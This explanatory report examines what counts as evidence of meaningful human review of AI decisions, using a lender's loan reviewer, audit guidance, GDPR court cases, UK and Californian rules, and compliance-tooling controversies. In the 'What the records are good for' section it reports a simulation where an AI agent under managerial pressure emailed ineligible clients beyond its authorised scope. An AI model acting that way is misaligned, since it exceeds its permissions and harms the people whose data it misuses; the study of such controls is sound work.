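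The same comparison helps decide how often to test, a question Langer and colleagues left open. The lender can check its log each month for changes in the AI's version, the review screen, the reviewers and their caseloads. If R3 caught 80% of seeded errors in February and the log shows R3's caseload doubled in March, it's time to run the test again.

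## How have auditors, courts and regulators weighed a record of human review?

Financial auditors have long faced a problem like the lender's. A company tells its auditor that a manager reviews the accounts every month, and offers the manager's signature as proof. Data-protection authorities and courts face a similar claim when a company says that a person, rather than a computer, made a decision. Auditors, authorities and courts generally want more evidence than a signature or a click, but they disagree about what else they need.

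### What a sign-off proves to an auditor

US law requires larger listed companies to have an outside auditor examine their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of the published accounts. In one common type, the management review control, a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates large differences. R3 does something similar when checking a recommendation against an application file.

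According to PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), guidance from the staff of the US audit regulator, verifying that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness". The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an industry body for US auditors, repeated the point and added that asking management is not sufficient either.

Auditors ask two separate questions about a control:

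- **Design effectiveness:** if competent people with the necessary authority carried out the control exactly as prescribed, would it prevent or detect errors large enough to matter?
- **Operating effectiveness:** does the control work that way in practice, and do the people who perform it have the necessary authority and competence?

If the lender's review screen leaves out the bank statements, the design is faulty and R3 cannot make up for it by being careful. If the screen shows everything but R3 reads none of it, the operation is faulty, though the design may be fine. The log entry for application A-20931 would look the same in both cases.

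Judging a design includes asking how precise it is. An analysis of revenue by location is normally more precise than one of the company's total, and a review that investigates small differences is more precise than one that ignores them. A manager at the lender who looked only at monthly totals might notice a surge in refusals of seasonal workers, but would not find the error in a single file.

To test operation, auditors can question staff (inquiry), watch them work (observation), read the documents (inspection) and repeat the work themselves (re-performance). PCAOB gives an example of a company with four branches. Each month, the controller of each branch compares its expenses with the forecast and the previous year, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor might then:

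1. consider whether this comparison, at this threshold, could reveal an important error;
2. judge whether the controllers and the chief financial officer are competent to do it;
3. pick some of the reviews, obtain the information the controller used, repeat the analysis, and compare the differences each of them found;
4. sit in on some of the meetings, or read summaries of them, to learn what people discussed and corrected.

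None of these steps relies on the controller's signature. The third resembles having experienced staff recheck R3's decisions, except that the auditor can also see which differences the controller chose to investigate, even in a month when the accounts were correct. R3's log entries contain nothing comparable, so an auditor could compare only the decisions. If the auditor repeated 25 randomly chosen R3 reviews, there would be a 28% chance (0.95 to the power of 25) that none involved a wrong recommendation. R3 could then have accepted all 25 recommendations unread and still matched the auditor on every one.

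Auditors are also not allowed to infer that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts, although errors that got past the control do count against it. The lender would be wrong to treat a month without complaints as proof of good reviewing, because the AI might have made few errors that month.

The guidance also suggests how the lender should organise its own checks. People who test a control are less objective if they report to whoever runs it, so R3's manager is a poor choice to lead the rechecking. If a review depends on computer-generated reports, the auditor has to test whether those reports are complete and accurate. The result of a summer test doesn't automatically hold at the end of the year. For a complex or subjective control, which loan review surely is, merely asking whether anything has changed is unlikely to be enough.

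Auditors have not always followed this advice. The regulator's report on its 2010 inspections covered 309 audits, and in 46 of them (15%) it found that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. That figure covers all types of control, but inspectors frequently cited poor testing of management reviews. Compliance Week's *All Management Review Controls articles* records some improvement in the 2018 inspections, though the regulator planned to keep its focus on these controls in 2019. The Center for Audit Quality's *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (2020) still discusses ways to address the difficulties that companies have in documenting such reviews and auditors have in evaluating them. The lender will probably find this hard too, particularly as a loan decision is often more open to argument than an expense total.

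### When does a decision count as human?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

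A lender therefore has a strong reason to show that a person took part, because genuine human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities require that involvement to be meaningful, so a reviewer who approves every score without examining it does not change the decision's legal status. The guidelines also treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies whether or not the applicant complains.

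The guidelines, as quoted by Zwenne (2022), describe a case close to the lender's. A decision is not solely automated if an automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account in the final decision. R3 would meet this description by weighing the applicant's summer wages, even if R3 then wrongly refused the loan. Article 22 is about whether a person really decided, so meeting it would not show an auditor whether the review catches errors.

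### Uber's evidence in Amsterdam

Four Uber drivers tested this rule after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes Uber's evidence of human involvement. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings. On paper, this was stronger than the lender's arrangement, in which a single reviewer decides each case.

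On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that three of the four closures were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary of the ruling, Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but did not show that this was much more than a symbolic act. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision.

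The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had intervened. The interview is fairly modest evidence, because it gives an employee the chance to learn information the software lacked but doesn't prove that the employee listened or that the driver had committed fraud.

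Courts can also disagree about the same evidence. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of its risk team in March 2021 (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), but the appeal court wanted to know what the team had actually contributed. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case, reports that a court ordered Uber in October 2023 to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the appeal court's April decision.

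The lender's evidence about A-20931 looks like Uber's evidence about the three drivers. It consists of a reviewer's ID, a click and perhaps a manual that tells reviewers to read the bank statements. A record of something R3 added to the case, such as a phone call to the hotel to ask about summer work, would be more persuasive.

### The 2026 Uber fine

A more recent dispute is about whether a human took part in the decisions at all. In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after 171 French drivers complained about events between 2018 and 2022. The case concerned temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French authority that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

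Uber disputes this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company replied that its policies include human reviews, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirmed in October 2026 that there was no final court decision.

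An ordinary log would be very useful evidence here. If it showed an entry from an identifiable employee between the low rating and the closure in each of the 126 cases, it would be hard to maintain that nobody was involved. Uber's position would be weak if the logging was complete and no closure had such an entry. The same entries would not have helped Uber in the 2023 case, because the company had already named the team and the court wanted to know what difference the team made.

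### When a score is already a decision

The EU Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The agency that calculated the score then falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though someone else makes the final decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similar view eight months earlier in a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator reports that drivers asked for details of the "fraud probability score" Ola gave them, among other things. The court treated the calculation of such scores as automated decision-making.

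Suppose the software company runs the loan model on its own computers and sends the lender a score for each applicant. If the lender draws strongly on those scores, the software company may be making Article 22 decisions itself. Someone would have to work out how strongly R3 and the other reviewers rely on the scores, and the obvious evidence is that they follow the AI in 96% of cases.

That figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI is right 95% of the time. Reviewers who judged every file independently and correctly would still agree with it in 95% of cases. A record of what reviewers decided before they saw the AI's recommendation would give a court better evidence.

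### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22 while making the test for human involvement more explicit. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may generally make significant automated decisions if they apply certain safeguards. Stricter limits apply where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

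The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what that means. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can really affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
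- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The lender could document most of the middle three with loan accounts, approval limits and training records. The first and last depend on what R3 does with each file, where the ordinary log provides the weakest evidence. The draft also tells organisations to record *how* the human was involved. A reviewer's ID and a timestamp may not satisfy this, though the guidance sets no format.

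The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Helping to design the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because it happens before the system assesses any particular person.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, describes evidence suggesting that employers' tools were making solely automated decisions in practice, although most employers thought the tools only supported decisions. Employers thought this because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand, but managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

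In one case study, a manager uses a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. The green candidates in the same recruitment round may have had a proper human decision.

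This creates a problem for a lender whose staff sensibly read the 1,000 most doubtful files in full and only glance at the other 9,000. Even if they caught every error, many of those 9,000 decisions might still count as solely automated under the ICO's reasoning. A lender in the UK could accept that and apply the safeguards to those cases, which seems better than making reviewers read every file equally quickly.

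The ICO's guidance may still change. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice, which the guidance will inform.

### California's definition

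California's rules on automated decision-making technology will impose duties on businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and set three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

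The second condition is the most demanding because it concerns what the reviewer does. A reviewer who has good training and a working override button but never analyses the files would fail it. The definition does not specify what record would prove that the analysis took place, so a Californian business has to decide that for itself.

### What each body accepts

The table compares the five approaches. The last column lists what each body looks for, which is not always a document a company could simply produce.

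| Body | What it wants to know | Not enough on its own | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator's staff | Does the review prevent or detect important errors? | A sign-off, or the absence of errors in the accounts | The steps the reviewer took, the conclusions, and often the auditor's own repeat of the work |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal (Uber) | Was the account closure solely automated? | A risk team and written protocols | How people influenced the decision; an undisputed interview was enough |
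| EU Court of Justice (SCHUFA) | Is the score itself an automated decision? | The fact that another organisation makes the final decision | How strongly that organisation draws on the score |
| UK regulator (draft guidance) | Was a person meaningfully involved in this decision? | A click, or occasional spot checks | A trained person with authority who considers the relevant data before the decision takes effect, and a record of how |
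| California's rules | Did the technology replace human decision-making? | Authority without analysis | A person who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision |

Only auditors routinely repeat the review to see whether they reach the same result. Courts and regulators mostly ask whether a person used real judgment, so a thoughtful reviewer who was usually wrong could satisfy them.

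### How far this carries over to the AI Act

No court has yet decided a case about a lender's oversight duties under the AI Act, because those duties do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The GDPR already applies, so if the applicant in A-20931 challenged the refusal now, the lender would have to defend R3's review under Article 22. The lender would be unwise to rely on the kind of evidence that failed for Uber.

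Rulings under Article 22 of the GDPR will not settle cases under the AI Act, because human involvement has a different role in each law. Under the GDPR, a lender whose reviewers only rubber-stamp decisions may be able to rely on the exception for contracts and offer applicants the required safeguards. The AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems in order to prevent or minimise risks. A review can involve enough human judgment to take a decision outside Article 22 and still do little to reduce those risks.

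The auditors' two questions, about design and operation, fit the AI Act reasonably well. Article 14 is mainly about design because it covers how the provider builds the system. The lender's duty to assign competent people with authority and support is closer to operation, though it does not require proof that those people catch errors. An EU authority does not have to follow American audit guidance or British or Californian rules, but it could still use the auditors' method of repeating a sample of reviews, which is a sensible way to test almost any human review.

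The authority could not adopt the auditors' view of how much error is acceptable, because auditors look for misstatements large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole. A wrongly refused loan of €12,000 would be far too small to count, but it may matter a great deal to the applicant.

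## Does evidence tooling turn oversight into box-ticking?

The worry that evidence tools will reduce oversight to box-ticking depends on a sequence of events. An indicator, such as a minimum review time, becomes a target. Reviewers and software sellers find the easiest way to meet it. The people who rely on the resulting evidence can't tell it apart from evidence of real oversight. Other organisations copy the arrangement, and eventually regulators and courts accept it as compliance. The sequence could stop at any step, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

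### Why indicators become targets

The AI Act sets no minimum review time or override rate, so a target would have to come from the lender, its auditor or the company that sells it a tool. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, explains why they might want one. Auditors often lack the time or expertise to judge an organisation's work directly, so they check its system for controlling that work. The organisation then has a reason to make itself auditable by favouring whatever leaves a record. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people while revealing little about the work.

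Power described two ways this goes wrong. In decoupling, the audit has its own staff and paperwork, and everyday work carries on as before. At the lender, a compliance officer would fill in a dashboard that R3 never sees. In colonisation, the audit changes the work because people start doing what the auditor can count. R3 would watch the timer instead of reading the bank statements. Power's book is an interpretation, drawn mostly from Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, and does not measure how common either outcome is.

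### Gaming a review time and an override quota

Suppose half of the lender's 400 monthly overrides are right. The reviewers then catch 200 of the AI's 500 errors (40%) and overturn 200 correct recommendations, which leaves 500 wrong decisions. A manager worries that 40-second reviews and a 4% override rate look like rubber-stamping, and therefore requires reviewers to keep every file open for at least two minutes and override at least 8% of recommendations.

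Reading one file at a time for two minutes would take the team 333 hours a month, or 67 hours per reviewer instead of 22. To save time, R3 opens 12 files at once in separate tabs. After two minutes, all 12 meet the minimum, but R3 has had an average of ten seconds to read each. If everyone did this, the team would finish in 28 hours.

The quota requires another 400 overrides. The easiest way for reviewers to meet it is to approve small loans that the AI refused, since applicants rarely complain about an approval and a default would cost the lender little. If the AI was right to refuse all 400, the reviewers catch no more errors than before and overturn 400 more correct recommendations, or 600 in total.

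| | Before the targets | After the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logged review time | 40 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Override rate | 4% | 8% |
| Time available to read each file | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Catch rate | 40% | 40% at best |
| Wrong decisions after review | 500 | 900 or more |

The first two rows, which the manager sees, have improved. The catch rate could easily have fallen, because R3 now has a quarter of the time. Picking the extra 400 overrides at random from the accepted cases would have caught only about a dozen more errors, raising the catch rate to about 42%.

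An auditor with the full log could spot both tricks. The tabs would show up as reviews that overlap in time, and a run of reversed small refusals would look odd. But even if the manager banned overlapping reviews, R3 could still leave each file open while answering email.

A minimum review time can be useful because it protects careful reviewers from pressure to hurry, which Debby Day said managers put on her at Cigna. If the lender's reviewers rush because of a productivity target, a minimum might give them time to read, but if they rush because they think the AI is always right, they will probably just wait until the time is up.

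### What the sellers have to gain

Solozobov surveyed eight areas of software for AI agents and found that suppliers tended to offer controls that customers can see at once, such as permission rules and budget limits. They neglected features that matter mainly after something goes wrong, such as a lasting record of each approval.

Solozobov considers this rational because visible features attract customers, while good records are useful only when somebody investigates. The survey was not exhaustive, but the same incentive would apply to a company selling oversight software to the lender.

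A similar pressure exists in the market for SOC 2 reports. For these reports, which business customers often request before signing a contract, an independent accountant examines the controls that protect a company's customer data. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reported that dozens of vendors now sell tools for preparing the reports, and that some promise compliance within weeks or even hours. Some of these vendors refer customers to accounting firms in their own networks. Accountants told the magazine that such promises push firms to tick boxes instead of assessing security critically, though these accountants compete with the networks and so have an interest in saying this. The vendors reply that their tools make the reports more accessible and efficient.

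### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar proofs of compliance. In March 2026, an anonymous client accused the company of supplying fake evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and of writing the auditors' conclusions itself (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver also alleged that a public page listing a client's security measures was complete before the client had done any work.

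The most specific evidence came from a leaked set of 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for typical phrases and found one sentence about security software in 493. Of these reports, 259 covered how well controls had worked over a period of months. According to DeepDelver, all 259 had identical test results and stated that certain controls could not be tested because the client had had no security incidents, significant staff changes or departing customers. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word every time.

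Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied this. The company said that it does not issue reports, and that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It also said that its pre-filled documents are only starting points for customers to edit, and that similar wording is normal when many companies adopt the same controls.

That explains why the descriptions of controls match, but not why 259 companies would have the same test results. The leaked files were drafts, and Delve says the auditors do their testing after the draft stage, so the drafts alone cannot prove that the final reports were identical or that nobody tested anything. They do suggest that a template supplied the results before an auditor had reached any, which would make it easy for an auditor to sign without checking, as DeepDelver alleges the auditors did.

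Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed audit firms that did not meet its standards, offered customers free re-audits and stopped any automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik still called the posts a mix of fabricated claims and data taken out of context, and said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal the files. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that Y Combinator, a prominent start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, had dropped the company from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". The changes to Delve's procedures and the loss of its listing do not establish fraud.

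### Can the buyer tell the difference?

Whoever is right about Delve, the leak shows why a buyer can struggle to recognise template evidence. One company could plausibly go three months without losing a customer. If 90% of companies did, and their results were independent, the chance of all 259 doing so would be about one in 700 billion (0.9 to the power of 259). But a buyer normally sees only one supplier's report and has nothing to compare it with.

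US accountants have drawn the same lesson for peer review, in which one firm checks another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026, which does not mention Delve. The guidance warns that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If reviewers see signs of trouble, such as unreasonably short timelines, they may select about five engagements led by different partners and compare them. Work does not meet professional standards if it produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because nobody designed it around the client's own risks.

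An inspector who sees only the log entry for A-20931, like a customer with only one report, can learn little about the quality of the review. Comparing R3's entries over a month would reveal much more, such as whether R3 had pasted the same reason into 300 refusals.

Some buyers do ask harder questions. DeepDelver's employer found that many large customers never read its report, but others asked to see a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. The company had never had one, and it lost several deals while held up in security reviews. It had also adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. The tool's customer therefore bore some responsibility, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable.

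### How a form becomes the standard

The best-known account of the last step in the chain is by Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law. Her book *Working Law* (2016) examines how US employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws did not specify what employers had to do, so employers created policies, grievance procedures and training programmes. Personnel staff and lawyers spread these between companies as good practice. Eventually judges began to treat them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the way organisations come to shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

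Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the idea on federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They found that judges became more likely over time to defer to such structures without examining whether they were adequate. This is much stronger evidence than an analogy, but it comes from one country and one area of law.

The conditions at the lender are similar. Article 14 of the AI Act is vague about how well people must oversee a system, and software companies are offering structures that fill the gap. The EU also has a quicker route to deference than the one Edelman studied. If a provider followed a harmonised oversight standard, authorities would have to presume that it complied, even if the standard required only features and records.

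So far, though, some courts have refused to defer. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was unpersuaded by Uber's risk team and written protocols, and a Californian court rejected Cigna's argument that a doctor's click meant a doctor had made the decision. Judges may become more accommodating once almost every company has the same dashboard, as Edelman's theory predicts. It is too early to know whether judges will defer under the AI Act.

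### New York City's audit law

New York City has one of the first laws to require audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that screen candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor mainly compares selection rates. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, women's impact ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not examine whether recruiters notice the tool's mistakes.

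*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. If the chain held, employers would have rushed to publish cheap audits. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

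This gives employers an incentive to document human involvement in order to avoid the audit. A company may escape it by saying that its recruiters weigh the software's score alongside other factors, even if they nearly always follow the score. The documentation would then replace a test of the system instead of adding to it.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law left important terms unclear, including who counts as an independent auditor, so the auditors, sellers and employers decided in practice what those terms meant. That resembles the early part of Edelman's account.

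Weak enforcement made the problem worse. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer protection department had applied the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but it had received only two in about two years, and rejected candidates often have no way of knowing that software was involved. The potential cases are not proven violations, but the difference in findings is hard to explain by the auditors' strictness alone.

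### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows the rule. Green examined 41 policies and identified two flaws: people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, and the policies still make governments' use of flawed algorithms look legitimate because a human appears to be in charge. When something goes wrong, blame can fall on the front-line employee instead of the people who chose the system.

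An evidence tool could strengthen this effect. If the lender's board sees a completeness score of 100% every month, it may approve the AI for larger loans without learning the catch rate. R3 would be a convenient person to blame because their name is on every decision.

Green's first flaw has good experimental support, although results vary with the task. The second is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without an oversight rule. Some might have dropped a bad algorithm, and others might have used it with no human check.

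### What the records are good for

One experiment shows that a log can be useful even if it prevents nothing. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and an AI agent that had to email quarterly results to clients. Only 14 of the 415 contacts in the database were eligible. A simulated manager sent six messages complaining that there were too few recipients, but never told the agent to break a rule.

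When the agent's instructions did not state who was eligible, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs and reached up to 220 recipients. Voroshilov then added four controls:

- a written statement of the agent's purpose;
- limits on which contacts it could retrieve;
- a log comparing what it was authorised to do with what it did;
- a check before each email.

With all four in place, the agent emailed no ineligible people in any of 15 runs.

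Voroshilov reports that the log had no effect on any outcome, which is unsurprising for a control that blocks nothing. But the experiment did not isolate the log's effect, because every version with any controls combined the log with at least one other. The result also cannot show whether logs deter people, because the experiment measured only an AI agent's behaviour.

The log did make later proof possible. Without it, the firm could have shown a regulator only the sent emails, all well written and with the right figures. An employee who approved them one at a time would have found nothing to object to, because the fault lay in who received them. A record of the agent's searches would have revealed the problem, because the agent looked beyond the eligible contacts in all 15 runs without controls. The record would also show when the agent had resisted pressure, which could help an honest firm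 defend itself. Voroshilov tested one invented firm, scored the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in selling governance advice, so the breach rate is not a reliable estimate for real companies.

Automated records also save money. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants can connect a tool to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. That could leave more time for judgment, unless firms cut the hours instead. Automation may also deter concealment, because a manager is less likely to delete an awkward entry from a log that shows deletions.

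The Delve allegations are a poor argument against automatic logging. DeepDelver complained that much of the product was pre-filled forms and screenshots that staff had to take by hand, though Delve says it supports more than 120 automated integrations. A record that software writes during real work is harder to fake in bulk than a form with an "accept" button. And a simple text search of digital files exposed the repeated wording.

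Power and Edelman described paper compliance long before AI governance dashboards existed, and auditors already distrusted a signature with no supporting evidence. Evidence tools make empty records easier to produce, but they also make it easier to compare thousands of records and find the empty ones. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone outside the organisation compares them.

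### Remedies

One remedy is to change who chooses and pays the assessor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence, such as depending on one software vendor for referrals or accepting its deadlines. Some vendors sell the audit as part of a package and set its price, although professional rules require the auditor to set the fee. Even without the vendor, the lender would still be paying its own assessor, who would have a reason to keep the client happy.

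Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a more thorough reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and faced random re-checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the reform combined several changes, the experiment does not show that independent pay alone would be enough. Pollution can also be measured again, whereas an assessor of loan reviews would need experts to decide which recommendations were wrong.

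Unannounced tests address the gaming more directly. If an outsider had put 50 deliberate errors into the lender's queue before the manager set the two targets, and another 50 afterward, the reviewers would have caught about 20 each time at best. The doubled override rate and tripled review time would not have hidden this. Catch rates can become targets too, but if the test also includes correct recommendations and its timing stays secret, reviewers have few ways to score well except by finding mistakes.

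Publishing what a score leaves out takes less work. The lender could state in its report that all seven types of record are complete, but that nobody has measured how many AI errors its reviewers catch. Such a gap can easily go unnoticed. In Voroshilov's experiment, an early summary table omitted one of the boundaries it was supposed to score, so a breach that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as a row of zeros. A reader could not have known whether the breach had never happened or had not been counted. But disclosure does little for customers who never open the report, and companies could end up including a standard disclaimer just to tick a box.

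The lender could also report the score of its weakest property instead of an average, as DEMM's maturity levels do. If it added a row for evidence that reviewers catch errors, its score would be zero until somebody tested the reviewers, however complete its other records were. This can be too harsh, since a trivial missing field would lower the score as much as the absence of any test. A seller could also restore a perfect score by removing the row, so somebody other than the seller has to choose which properties are scored.

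Green would go further. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. Applied to the lender, this would mean testing reviewers on old applications to measure their catch rate before the AI handled any live ones.
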